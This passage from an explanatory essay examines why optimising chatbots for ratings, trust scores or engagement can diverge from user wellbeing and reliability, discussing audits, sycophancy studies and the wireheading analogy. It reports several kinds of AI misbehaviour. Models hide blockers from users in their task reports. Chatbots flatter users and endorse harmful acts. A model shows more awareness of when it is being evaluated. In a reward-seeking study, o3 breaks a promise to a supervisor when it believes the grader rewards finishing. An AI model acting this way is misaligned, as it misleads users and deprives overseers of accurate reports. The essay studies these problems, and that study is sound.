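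Facebook accepted a drop in use, estimating that related changes to its video product had reduced time spent on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. But the blog post's author found no public evaluation of whether people's wellbeing improved, and called this the biggest weakness of the work. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on leaked company documents, that Facebook's own researchers had seen publishers and political parties turning to outrage because angry posts attracted the comments and shares that the new ranking rewarded. Although the people on the panel had chosen what was meaningful to them, the ranking could also reward angry arguments between strangers.

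YouTube's experience was more encouraging, though the evidence is thinner. Between 2012 and 2016, while trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, it began suppressing clickbait and added measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility" to what its algorithm optimised. Suppressing clickbait reduced viewing at first, but viewing recovered within months as people looked for more satisfying videos. This recovery supports the view that what is good for users is often good for the company in the end. It is weak evidence about wellbeing, because it was a recovery in viewing time and YouTube didn't disclose exactly what its new metrics measured.

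Facebook's feed ranked posts that other people wrote, and those people took time to learn what the ranking rewarded. But training a chatbot directly changes what it writes, so a flaw in the measure could affect its behaviour within a few rounds of training.

### An opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose that AI providers offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in, and the ordinary chatbot would stay as it is for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can usually judge an answer at once.

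Users would also choose a role for the chatbot. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them when it matters. If the coach disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch roles.

One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Replying that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable once. If the chatbot gives the same reassurance for weeks, the user may put off facing the possibility that the other person isn't interested, but rating each reply separately wouldn't penalise that effect.

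Anderson and colleagues describe several ways to train a chatbot to do better. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider someone else's perspective. They acknowledge that researchers would first have to check these features against outcomes that matter. Training on the features would create the same incentive to game them as training on hearts. A chatbot rewarded for perspective-taking might end every reply by asking how the other person felt, even when this was irrelevant.

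A more resource-intensive method trains a second model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome, then rewards each reply by the change in that prediction. Suppose the prediction starts at 40 out of 100, moves to 45, then 38, then 50, and the user's actual score a month later is 44. The rewards are +5, −7 and +12, followed by −6 when the actual score arrives. They add up to +4, the difference between the actual score and the first prediction. Raising the prediction alone doesn't increase the chatbot's total reward, because the last step subtracts any increase that the actual score doesn't support.

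That protection works only if the company collects a real outcome. If it used the predictor's final guess for users who never answered the follow-up, the total would be +10, which would reward replies for impressing the predictor. Even with a real answer, this method only divides the reward among the replies, so the company still has to choose an outcome worth pursuing.

The most expensive method compares whole conversations by what followed and gives a higher rank to those that led to less regret or greater clarity. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later. Providers would first use the answers to evaluate the mode, and train on them only after validating them.

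Their proposal is more careful than replacing thumbs-up ratings with a wellbeing score, but making the mode optional makes its effect harder to evaluate. People who ask for a coach are probably readier to change than people who don't, so they might improve more even if the coach did nothing. Comparing them with people who also asked for a coach but were randomly assigned to a waiting list would solve this.

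Some critics would leave training unchanged and add the roles through instructions and interface design, which is faster. Anderson and colleagues reply that a coach built on a model trained for approval would keep reverting to pleasing the user. Their argument is plausible, and a provider could test it by comparing such a coach with one trained for the role.

### Training on a measure or keeping it for audits

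A delayed follow-up can't show on its own whether the chatbot helped, because a user who is less lonely in June may have met someone in May. Denton and colleagues add that such evidence usually arrives after developers have built the model and rarely influences how they train it.

A *randomised holdout* deals with the first of these problems. The company gives an update to most users but keeps a randomly chosen group on the old version for, say, six months. Exams, winters and new relationships affect both groups about equally, so any difference in their wellbeing is likely to come from the update. The comparison has to include everyone in each group, even those who stopped using the app. A holdout also doesn't correct the bias from polite answers if users are fonder of one version than the other.

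A company can use a holdout to measure what an update did, but if it then keeps whichever version scores highest, it is optimising the score. An *audit measure* is one the company never trains on or uses to rank versions. For example, an outside organisation might ask a random sample of users how many people they had spent time with in the past week, and tell the company only whether the new version had made things clearly worse. Once a version passed, the company would gain nothing by raising its score. OpenAI's promise to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch similarly works as a veto rather than a target.

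Audits lose their value if companies can retake them freely. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a harmful version 5% of the time. A company that kept submitting harmful versions until one passed would have a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, even if it didn't intend to cheat. An auditor could limit attempts and change the questions from time to time. The Partnership on AI blog post similarly advises companies to keep re-evaluating their metrics, because every target invites gaming and so may only be useful for a limited time.

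### What an audit would cost

How many people an audit needs depends mostly on how small an effect it has to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

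| Effect to detect | People needed in each group | Recruits in each group if a quarter drop out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 2,090 |
| 0.06 standard deviations | 4,360 | 5,810 |

Realistic effects on wellbeing are small. Giving up AI assistants for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, and people who discussed emotional matters with a chatbot for a month ended up 0.06 lower in emotional health than people who discussed politics. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2 points, a fifth of the change considered clinically relevant. But an average loss of 2 points could mean that one user in five lost 10 points and the rest lost nothing, so an effect this small is still worth detecting.

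A company with millions of users could easily recruit this many people. Even the larger audit would involve fewer than 12,000, and paying each of them $50 would cost about $580,000. A small start-up might struggle, though it could share an auditor with others.

The effect of a single reply on wellbeing may be too small to measure. Suppose a user receives 20 replies a day for a month, or 600 replies, and together they lower wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations. If the effect is spread evenly, each reply lowers wellbeing by 0.0001 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 1.6 billion people in each group, all receiving the same reply at the same point in their conversations. Some replies matter far more than others, such as one that persuades a user to leave their job, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

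Wellbeing can therefore serve as a check on a whole version of a chatbot, but not as a direct reward for each response. A large company could choose between versions by measuring their users' wellbeing months later. Comparing 20 versions at 1,570 people each would take 31,400 people. This would be much slower than training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company would still be selecting for whatever raises people's survey answers, including lower standards and politeness. It would need a separate audit measure to detect this.

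### Privacy, paternalism and new ways to game

Measuring people's lives for months is more intrusive than asking for a thumbs up. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups could encourage surveillance, and argue that participation should be voluntary and data collection kept to a minimum. They also point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. An audit needs only a few thousand volunteers and no access to what they wrote.

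The wellbeing mode is harder to reconcile with privacy. Anderson and colleagues want it to look for patterns such as worsening sleep, repeated requests for reassurance and growing dependence on the chatbot. Detecting these requires tracking a user's most personal conversations over weeks or months. Relying on voluntary follow-ups would collect less data, but volunteers may differ from other users, and those with the most to hide may be doing worst.

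Others object that a company which optimises for wellbeing has to decide what a good life is. A nurse who works nights, for example, may not want a chatbot to track how often she socialises. But believing that friendship is good for people doesn't require imposing it on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold a highly élitist theory of wellbeing and still oppose all paternalistic interference, and that an objective list can include autonomy. Auditing a product for its effects on wellbeing is also less paternalistic than coaching its users, since an audit restricts what the company may release and doesn't tell users how to live.

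Letting people choose the mode and set its goals answers much, but not all, of the objection. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want someone to audit those too. The Partnership on AI blog post says that the people affected should help choose the metric, but that it isn't obvious how to put such a question to a billion users. Goals can also change. If someone sets out to make two friends and six months later changes the goal to enjoying their own company, they may have learned something about themselves, or the chatbot may have talked them out of the original goal. Keeping the original goal on record would at least let researchers see whether users' goals tend to drift towards what the chatbot can provide.

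The hardest objection to answer is that any new measure can be gamed in new ways. If a company rewarded progress towards goals, its chatbot could encourage people to set easier ones. If it rewarded low regret, the chatbot could persuade people that they had made the right choice. Even time spent with friends, which a chatbot can't change just by improving someone's mood, would go up if the chatbot nagged users into seeing people they didn't like.

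Using several measures makes gaming harder, because behaviour that improves one will often worsen another. If a chatbot nags people to meet, they might meet more often but enjoy it less. A chatbot could still find behaviour that improved every measure the company trained on without helping anyone. The company would be more likely to notice this if it had kept at least one good measure out of training, even though using that measure could have improved the training.

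## When trust scores rise without reliability

Companies also ask users how much they trust a product. Trust should be easier to audit than wellbeing, because for many questions someone can check whether the chatbot was right. A company that tracks only the trust score skips that check, so a product can raise its score by removing users' doubts while making as many errors as before.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

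*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help even though it might not. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as acting on an answer without checking it. *Trustworthiness* is whether the system does what people trust it to do. A survey measures trust, and a log of what users did with an answer measures reliance, but neither measures trustworthiness.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews what makes people rely on automated systems. Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a system is too complex to understand completely. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can't inspect how it reached its answer, so they have to decide partly on trust whether to rely on it. Lee and See call it *misuse* when people rely on automation inappropriately and *disuse* when they reject help it could have given them. Raising trust tends to reduce disuse and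 increase misuse, so whether it helps depends on which problem was bigger.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) treats trust as the belief that a system will keep a contract, which may be unspoken. A tax chatbot's contract might be that it gives the current rules and admits when it doesn't know them. Trust is *warranted* if it comes from the system's ability to keep the contract, for example because a user sees that its reasoning is sound or that its past answers turned out well. Trust that comes from a pleasant manner is unwarranted even if the chatbot is good, because the user would go on trusting it if it got worse.

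### More acceptance, worse decisions

*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the system's reliability. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot a tax question, and it gets 70 right. The company then releases a version that makes just as many mistakes but sounds more confident.

| | Old version: accepted | Old version: rejected | New version: accepted | New version: rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
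| 70 right answers | 60 | 10 | 66 | 4 |
| 30 wrong answers | 8 | 22 | 24 | 6 |

People now accept 90 answers instead of 68, and trust survey scores would probably rise similarly. But good decisions, meaning accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, have fallen from 82 to 72. With the new version, people accept 6 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones.

That could still be a good trade. If accepting a right answer gains $b$ and accepting a wrong one costs $c$, the change in value is

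$$6b - 16c$$

which is positive only if $b$ is more than about 2.7 times $c$. This may be true of film recommendations, where a bad one wastes ten minutes. It is unlikely to be true of tax. If people had started out rejecting most of the right answers, the same increase in confidence might have helped them.

### Confident tone, long explanations and familiarity

A confident tone is a useful clue when speakers sound less sure of their wrong answers. How far any clue should change someone's mind follows from Bayes' rule:

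$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{clue})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{clue})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose human advisers sound certain in 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. Sounding certain then doubles the odds that an answer is right. Someone who applies the same rule to a chatbot that is right 70% of the time will think a certain-sounding answer has an 82% chance of being right. If the chatbot always sounds certain, its tone carries no information and the chance is still 70%.

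Many chatbots are close to that case. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that developers design most public chatbots to sound confident and eloquent by default, even when they are making things up. Learners often miss the errors, which Li and colleagues attribute to mental overload and wanting quick results as well as overtrust, so a humbler tone might not fix the whole problem.

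By the same reasoning, long explanations should raise trust only if wrong answers are harder to explain well than right ones. People often do find wrong answers harder to explain, because someone who hasn't done the work tends to get stuck on the details. But a language model can write six fluent paragraphs supporting a right or wrong answer, and they needn't describe how it reached that answer. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) does cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. That gives readers some protection against bad arguments, but less against good arguments for wrong answers.

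Trust may also change because people get used to a product. Akbulut and colleagues asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a chatbot that had information about them from a survey or earlier conversations, and others used one that had none. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. A company that surveys the same users in March and June could therefore see their trust change even if it had not changed the product.

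Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes research in which long conversations, with details about the user in memory, made chatbots more likely to mirror the user's views and less accurate. If the user's trust grows with familiarity in such a conversation, it will rise as the chatbot's reliability falls.

### Agreement

Agreement is harder to discount than tone because it looks like confirmation. *The Yes-Bot Problem*, a blog post by Mishra (2025), describes a test of five language models in a simulated classroom, where students asked them to check work. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by up to the same amount when the student mentioned the right one.

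This can make a tutor look better while it gets worse at its job. Suppose it is right 70% of the time when students mention no answer, and the full 15 points are added when they mention the right answer and subtracted when they mention a wrong one. If 70% of students mention the right answer and the rest mention a wrong one, the tutor is right for 85% of the first group and 55% of the second, or 76% overall. Its accuracy has risen by six points, but it now gives the right answer to fewer of the students with wrong answers, who are the ones who needed checking.

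Personal advice rarely has a known correct answer, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used human responses as the standard in their *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 models and measured what share of the replies that took a clear position endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often on average. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

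Those last two figures need some care. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, so a second group of people would also have sided with some of the posters. Cheng and colleagues checked other human baselines and reached the same conclusion. The 47% excludes replies that took no clear position, which made up more than three quarters of the typical model's replies. Across all the statements, the rate of explicit endorsement was closer to one in ten. The models are also no longer new. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the tests ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

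### What flattery did to judgement and trust

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people had blamed them, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of a chatbot. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

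The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the flattering reply than after the critical one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
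| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Nobody tracked what participants did afterwards in their own lives. But if a lonely person has quarrelled with their sister, a chatbot that takes their side could raise its trust score while making them less likely to apologise and leaving them with even less company.

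The preprint lists the questions behind the trust scores. People rated the chatbot's ability by how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous it seemed, though after one conversation they had hardly any evidence of whether it was dependable or consistent. In the live chats, the chatbot's verdict was chosen at random before anyone typed a word, so neither version's verdict was evidence of who was right. People still thought the flattering version was more capable.

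Part of the gap in trust between the flattering and critical chatbots may be reasonable. People who had been in the right had good reason to distrust a chatbot that insisted they were wrong. This explanation works less well for the imagined conflicts, where the critical reply matched what most people thought and still scored lower. The experiments also had no neutral group, so they can't show whether flattery raised trust or criticism lowered it, but training a chatbot on trust scores would produce more flattery in either case.

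Warmth had much less effect than agreement. In one experiment, half the replies sounded like a friend and half like a machine, but tone made no significant difference to rated quality, willingness to return or people's view of the conflict. Its only significant effect was on trust in the adviser's morals, which flattery raised less when the reply was warm. A single reply is a weak test of warmth, which might matter more over weeks, but people in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial found warm and cold chatbots equally helpful.

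In another experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, by 0.56 points for ability and 1.09 for morals. Yet flattery changed participants' views of the conflict about as much in both groups. A low trust score therefore doesn't show that users are resisting the flattery.

People may also prefer an agreeable chatbot even when a challenging one would teach them more. If so, a company that chose between them based on ratings would pick the agreeable one, much as OpenAI did when it released its flattering GPT-4o update.

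### Silence about failures

Users won't trust a product less because of a failure they never hear about. This matters more now that AI systems do long tasks on their own and report back at the end, because the user may read only the report.

OpenAI found this kind of silence in two models it released in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

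To see how such omissions could affect trust, suppose an older model gets stuck on 10 of every 100 tasks and reports this for nine of them, while a newer model gets stuck on eight and reports this for three.

| | Tasks blocked | Failures the user hears about | Failures hidden from the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Newer model | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The newer model is slightly more capable, but it seems three times as reliable to its user. The user is also likely to check its work less, which makes the five hidden failures harder to find. Someone who reconciles the accounts a month later may discover one of them, but the company will already have collected its trust score by then.

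OpenAI's tests measured what the models left out, so they provide no evidence that optimising for trust caused the omissions. Rewarding models for finished tasks could also cause them if the grader looked only at the report.

### A measure that is hard to game

A better measure of trust would ask whether people accept the right answers more often than the wrong ones:

$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

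In the tax example, people accepted 86% of the old version's right answers and 27% of its wrong ones, so $D$ is 59 points. For the new version, $D$ is 94% minus 80%, or 14 points. Someone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer scores zero. Flattery, warmth and a confident tone would do little to raise $D$ if they made people accept both right and wrong answers more readily. To raise it, a chatbot has to help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, for example by sounding unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

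At the end of a study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants collected alternative uses for a household item with help from an AI that suggested some impossible ones. The researchers led participants to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, then counted how many impossible suggestions they accepted. Offering money is sensible because it makes people show their reliance on the AI instead of describing their trust in it. But a person who rejected every suggestion would score perfectly on this measure, so an auditor also needs to count the good suggestions that people reject.

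Measuring $D$ also takes fewer people than an audit of wellbeing, which needs thousands. An auditor would need people to judge about 530 right and 530 wrong answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in $D$ from 59 to 49 points caused by people accepting more wrong answers. If each person judged ten answers, the two versions together would require about 210 people, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

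A company could still cheat by making its chatbot refuse every hard question, or by making its mistakes so obvious that anyone would catch them. An auditor can guard against the first by counting refusals, and against the second by drawing the wrong answers from mistakes the product has made in ordinary use. The auditor would also have to make the test look like ordinary use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. A model that admits its doubts only when it detects a test would get a good trust score that its behaviour with real users does not justify.

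An auditor could test a chatbot for contradictions on questions without an answer key, such as who was to blame for a quarrel. The auditor would give it the same facts twice, once from each person's side, and count how often it told both that they were in the right. A chatbot could pass by never taking sides, so the auditor would also need to record how often it gave a verdict. Volunteers who hadn't seen these results could then use different versions of the chatbot and rate how much they trusted each one. If they trusted a version that backed both sides in 40% of quarrels as much as one that did so in 5%, their trust would not reflect how well the chatbot judges quarrels.

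## Where the wireheading analogy fails

An audit can show that people trust a chatbot more than it deserves, but not that the chatbot affects them as an electrode affects a rat. The wireheading analogy suggests a victim who acts alone, whose beliefs play no part, who never tires of the reward and who eventually starves. Few chatbot users fit that description. But some of these differences matter less than they seem to, and others make the chatbot more worrying than the electrode.

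### Who presses the pedal

Olds's rats pressed the pedal themselves, and a chatbot's user also chooses to open the app. But nobody made money when the rats pressed the pedal, while a company decides how the chatbot talks and often earns more when the user stays.

The wireheading analogy captures addiction but leaves out exploitation. An adult who decides to try heroin and can't stop is addicted. A teenager who gets hooked on a dealer's free sample is addicted too, but the dealer has also exploited them. The two may behave the same way afterwards, but they became addicted differently, and different things would have prevented it. Wireheading is self-stimulation, so it has no equivalent of the dealer, who can see which samples bring people back and change the next one. People who waste their own evenings contend only with their own ingenuity, whereas a company can test its ideas on millions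 of users.

Exploitation doesn't require addiction. Someone who stays ten minutes longer because an AI companion hinted at a secret isn't acting compulsively, but the app has still taken advantage of their curiosity.

One way to test for exploitation is to ask what users would have agreed to in advance. Some video games sell "loot boxes", whose contents players discover only after paying. A player who has spent $1,000 and six months on such a game might never have started had they known the total. A lonely person might agree to a pleasant chat every evening but not to a year of losing touch with friends. If they would have agreed to both, the company is much harder to accuse of exploiting them. In practice a company can't obtain this consent properly, because it doesn't know which users will lose touch.

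The presence of another party also raises the question of manipulation, which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) assesses by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. According to the paper, a system's incentive to change people depends on its power over them. A system that can easily influence people will often have such an incentive, because its reward usually depends on what they do.

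Covertness is a less reliable sign of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives guilt trips as an example of manipulation that need not be hidden. A user may know why an AI companion is pleading with them to stay and still find it hard to leave, so a label explaining the tactic might not help much.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that AI writers also use "wireheading" for a system that drugs people to make them happy. That version involves two parties and fits chatbots better, but the rat experiments support it less because they studied what animals do to themselves.

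### Words instead of current

An electrode affects a rat regardless of what it believes, whereas a chatbot works through words, which can be true and useful. If someone thinks a friend has dropped them, and the chatbot points out that the friend has just had a baby, they may feel better because they understand the situation better.

Tomasik (2014) argues that rewards based on beliefs are harder to fake than rewards based on raw sensation. People can take a drug that imitates pleasure, but they can't change their beliefs at will. An animal running from a predator can't easily convince itself that it is relaxing on a beach. The rewards of romance are also hard to fake, because they depend partly on believing that the other person loves you.

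This argument explains why people have trouble deceiving themselves, but that difficulty does little to protect them from being deceived by others. A lonely person can't just decide that somebody loves them, but an AI companion can tell them so every night and support the claim by remembering their birthday. Tomasik also notes that people sometimes set out to change their own beliefs, for example by turning to a favourite news source to debunk a troubling fact, and a sycophantic chatbot can serve the same purpose at any hour.

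Users can check a chatbot's words, a defence they don't have against an electrode's current. Praise loses much of its effect once a novelist learns that the chatbot praises every novel, whereas an electrode still works on someone who understands it. But some of a chatbot's effects persist despite such knowledge, as in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, where people felt less lonely even when they knew they were talking to a chatbot. That makes the chatbot a little more like an electrode, or perhaps more like music, which also cheers people up without telling them anything false.

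### Appeal that fades

People in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial found warm chatbots less engaging over time, and they liked very warm ones less than moderately warm ones. With drugs and gambling, by contrast, a larger dose usually deepens dependence. Olds's rats, given an hour a day with the pedal, usually kept pressing at the same rate for as many months as he tested them.

However, rats did not always press the lever more when the current was stronger. Olds found that when he raised the current in the middle of the hypothalamus, they pressed more, then less for a while as the current spread into nearby areas where stimulation is unpleasant. An excessive dose can therefore put off rats as well as chatbot users. In part of the forebrain, pressing jumped to about 500 times an hour, and stronger currents did not increase it further.

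Fading enjoyment isn't evidence against addiction either. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, addiction develops as wanting grows while liking stays the same or falls. It matters more whether users want the chatbot less as they enjoy it less, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial they didn't seem to.

Boredom offers some protection. Tomasik points out that a simple learner that never got bored might keep exploiting one source of reward until it died of exhaustion. But boredom works best against a product that stays the same, as the chatbots in the trial did. A company whose users are getting bored can give them a new character, a new voice or a new model.

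### Leaving, complaining and changing the metric

Unlike a rat in a box, a user can delete the app. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, about a year after the first, 108 (roughly a quarter) had stopped using the app. The true share may differ because most of the original participants didn't reply. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed. Mainly wanting companionship or confiding in the chatbots made no clear difference.

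Among the 331 who stayed, the number who described their relationship with chatbots at least partly in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. They may have found something they liked, but the figures also show why the freedom to leave is an imperfect safeguard, since the heaviest users are the least likely to leave.

Unlike a pedal, an app can also respond when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found farewells in 11.5% of real conversations on Flourish, the wellbeing app, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and among the most engaged users they appeared in more than half of conversations. The users most valuable to an app are therefore also the most likely to tell it they are leaving.

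Companies can also intervene. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and Cursor changed the reward that its coding model had learned to game. The pedal in Olds's box triggered the current directly, but people are involved at several points between a chatbot's behaviour and its next round of training, and any of them can notice that something is wrong.

The people working on a product can notice when its metric stops tracking wellbeing. This is probably the most important difference from wireheading, because a company has a lot of control over what those people see. A team that sees only ratings can't tell when the ratings are misleading. If it also asks users months later how their lives are going, it has a real chance of catching its mistake.

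### When feeling bad is the problem

The analogy assumes that a sign and its condition are separate, but in depression low mood is part of the illness itself.

Doctors have tried to treat depression by stimulating the brain's reward pathways. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) reviews research on one of these, the medial forebrain bundle, which rats work relentlessly to stimulate. Several research teams have reported strong and lasting relief in a substantial proportion of patients who had not responded to other treatments. In case reports, symptoms returned soon after the current stopped and eased once it resumed. Longer randomised trials have not yet shown a clear difference between real and sham stimulation. The treatment is therefore unproven, but if it works, stimulation much like a wirehead's can be good for a patient.

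The same review gives a reason not to equate a better mood with recovery. Stimulant drugs can lift mood quickly, but usually only briefly, and trials have mostly failed to show that they treat depression. Depressed people rate sweet drinks about as pleasant as other people do, but they are less willing to make an effort for rewards, and they use what they know about rewards less efficiently when choosing what to do. An entertaining chatbot provides pleasure for almost no effort, so it might leave these problems unchanged.

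*Behavioural activation*, a therapy that helps depressed people do more things they find rewarding, works. A chatbot that helped someone plan a walk with a friend, and later asked how it went, would offer a simple version of it. A mood rating at the end of the chat couldn't distinguish this help from the brief lift of a stimulant, and might even be higher after the stimulant. Mood is therefore more closely tied to depression than to isolation or debt, but it can still improve when the depression hasn't.

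### Starvation and displacement

The best-known image of wireheading is a rat that starves beside its food. Nothing like that happened in the chatbot trials, which mostly found either no lasting benefit or signs that the product had displaced something better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement may describe their results better than severe dependency does, although they warn that vulnerable users may be directly harmed.

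But displacement may also explain what happened to the rats. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, experimenters stimulated rats' medial forebrain bundles continuously for up to six weeks, so the rats didn't need to press anything. They lost weight at first, but this stopped within one to three weeks, and they then gained weight steadily while the stimulation continued. The paper contrasts this with earlier reports of rats that chose self-stimulation over food even when it led to starvation.

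The experimenters used a clinical pattern of stimulation, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the current alone doesn't starve a rat. A rat that presses a pedal 5,000 times an hour has hardly any time to eat, and keeps choosing the pedal over the food. Ten minutes a day with a chatbot leaves plenty of time for friends, while five hours may not. On this reading, how much of a user's life a product displaces is a better guide to its danger than how much pleasure it gives.

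### Gaming without pursuing reward

AI researchers also apply the analogy to the system itself, comparing its pursuit of approval to the rat's pursuit of electrical brain stimulation. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a trained system need not pursue reward at all. Under Turner's demanding standard, a system pursues reward only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

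When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, each reward strengthens whatever led it to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot needn't think about reward for this to work. If it later discovers a button that delivers reward directly, its training has given it no reason to press the button.

Training selects systems that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean they will want reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it did not produce creatures that aim to pass on as many as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours an attraction to red objects as strongly as a desire for reward.

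If Turner is right, a chatbot probably doesn't crave five-star ratings, but it can still game them. Suppose 10% of its replies to lonely users soothe them and the rest suggest something practical. Users give a thumbs up to 6% of the soothing replies and 5% of the practical ones. If each round of training makes replies more common in proportion to their thumbs up, the share $s_n$ of soothing replies after $n$ rounds follows from

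$$\frac{s_n}{1 - s_n} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \left(\frac{6}{5}\right)^n$$

After 20 rounds, 81% of the replies are soothing, even though the chatbot has no plan to please anyone and the difference in approval is only one percentage point.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that patterns of thought gain influence over an AI's behaviour if they lead to behaviour that training selects. Very different motives can do equally well in training. One system might seek reward, another might want power later and behave well to get it, and a third might have a patchwork of habits that happen to score highly. The chatbot that Meta trained on hearts could score highly through a habit of saying goodbye, without seeking reward.

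Developers who search a chatbot's written reasoning for an intention to manipulate would therefore miss gaming that arises from habit. They would learn more by checking which kinds of reply the training makes more common.

It also matters for the law. Franklin and colleagues discuss a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. A chatbot that manipulates people through learned habit might not meet this definition. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) offers several ways around this, including looking at the designers' intentions or asking whether someone could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence. Foreseeability suits products well, because a company that has seen its own test results can't easily defend itself by arguing that its chatbot didn't intend harm.

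### Do current models pursue reward?

Turner limited the argument to a common family of training methods and acknowledged not having analysed how it applies to language models already trained on large amounts of text. Such models learn about rewards and graders from that text before any training with rewards begins.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the usually automated process that scores their answers. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor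 and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

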